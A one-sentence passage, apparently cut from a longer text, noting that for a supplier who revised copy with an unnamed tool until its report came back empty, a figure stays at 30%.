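For a supplier who has tried the same tool and adjusted the copy until the report came back empty, it stays at 30%.
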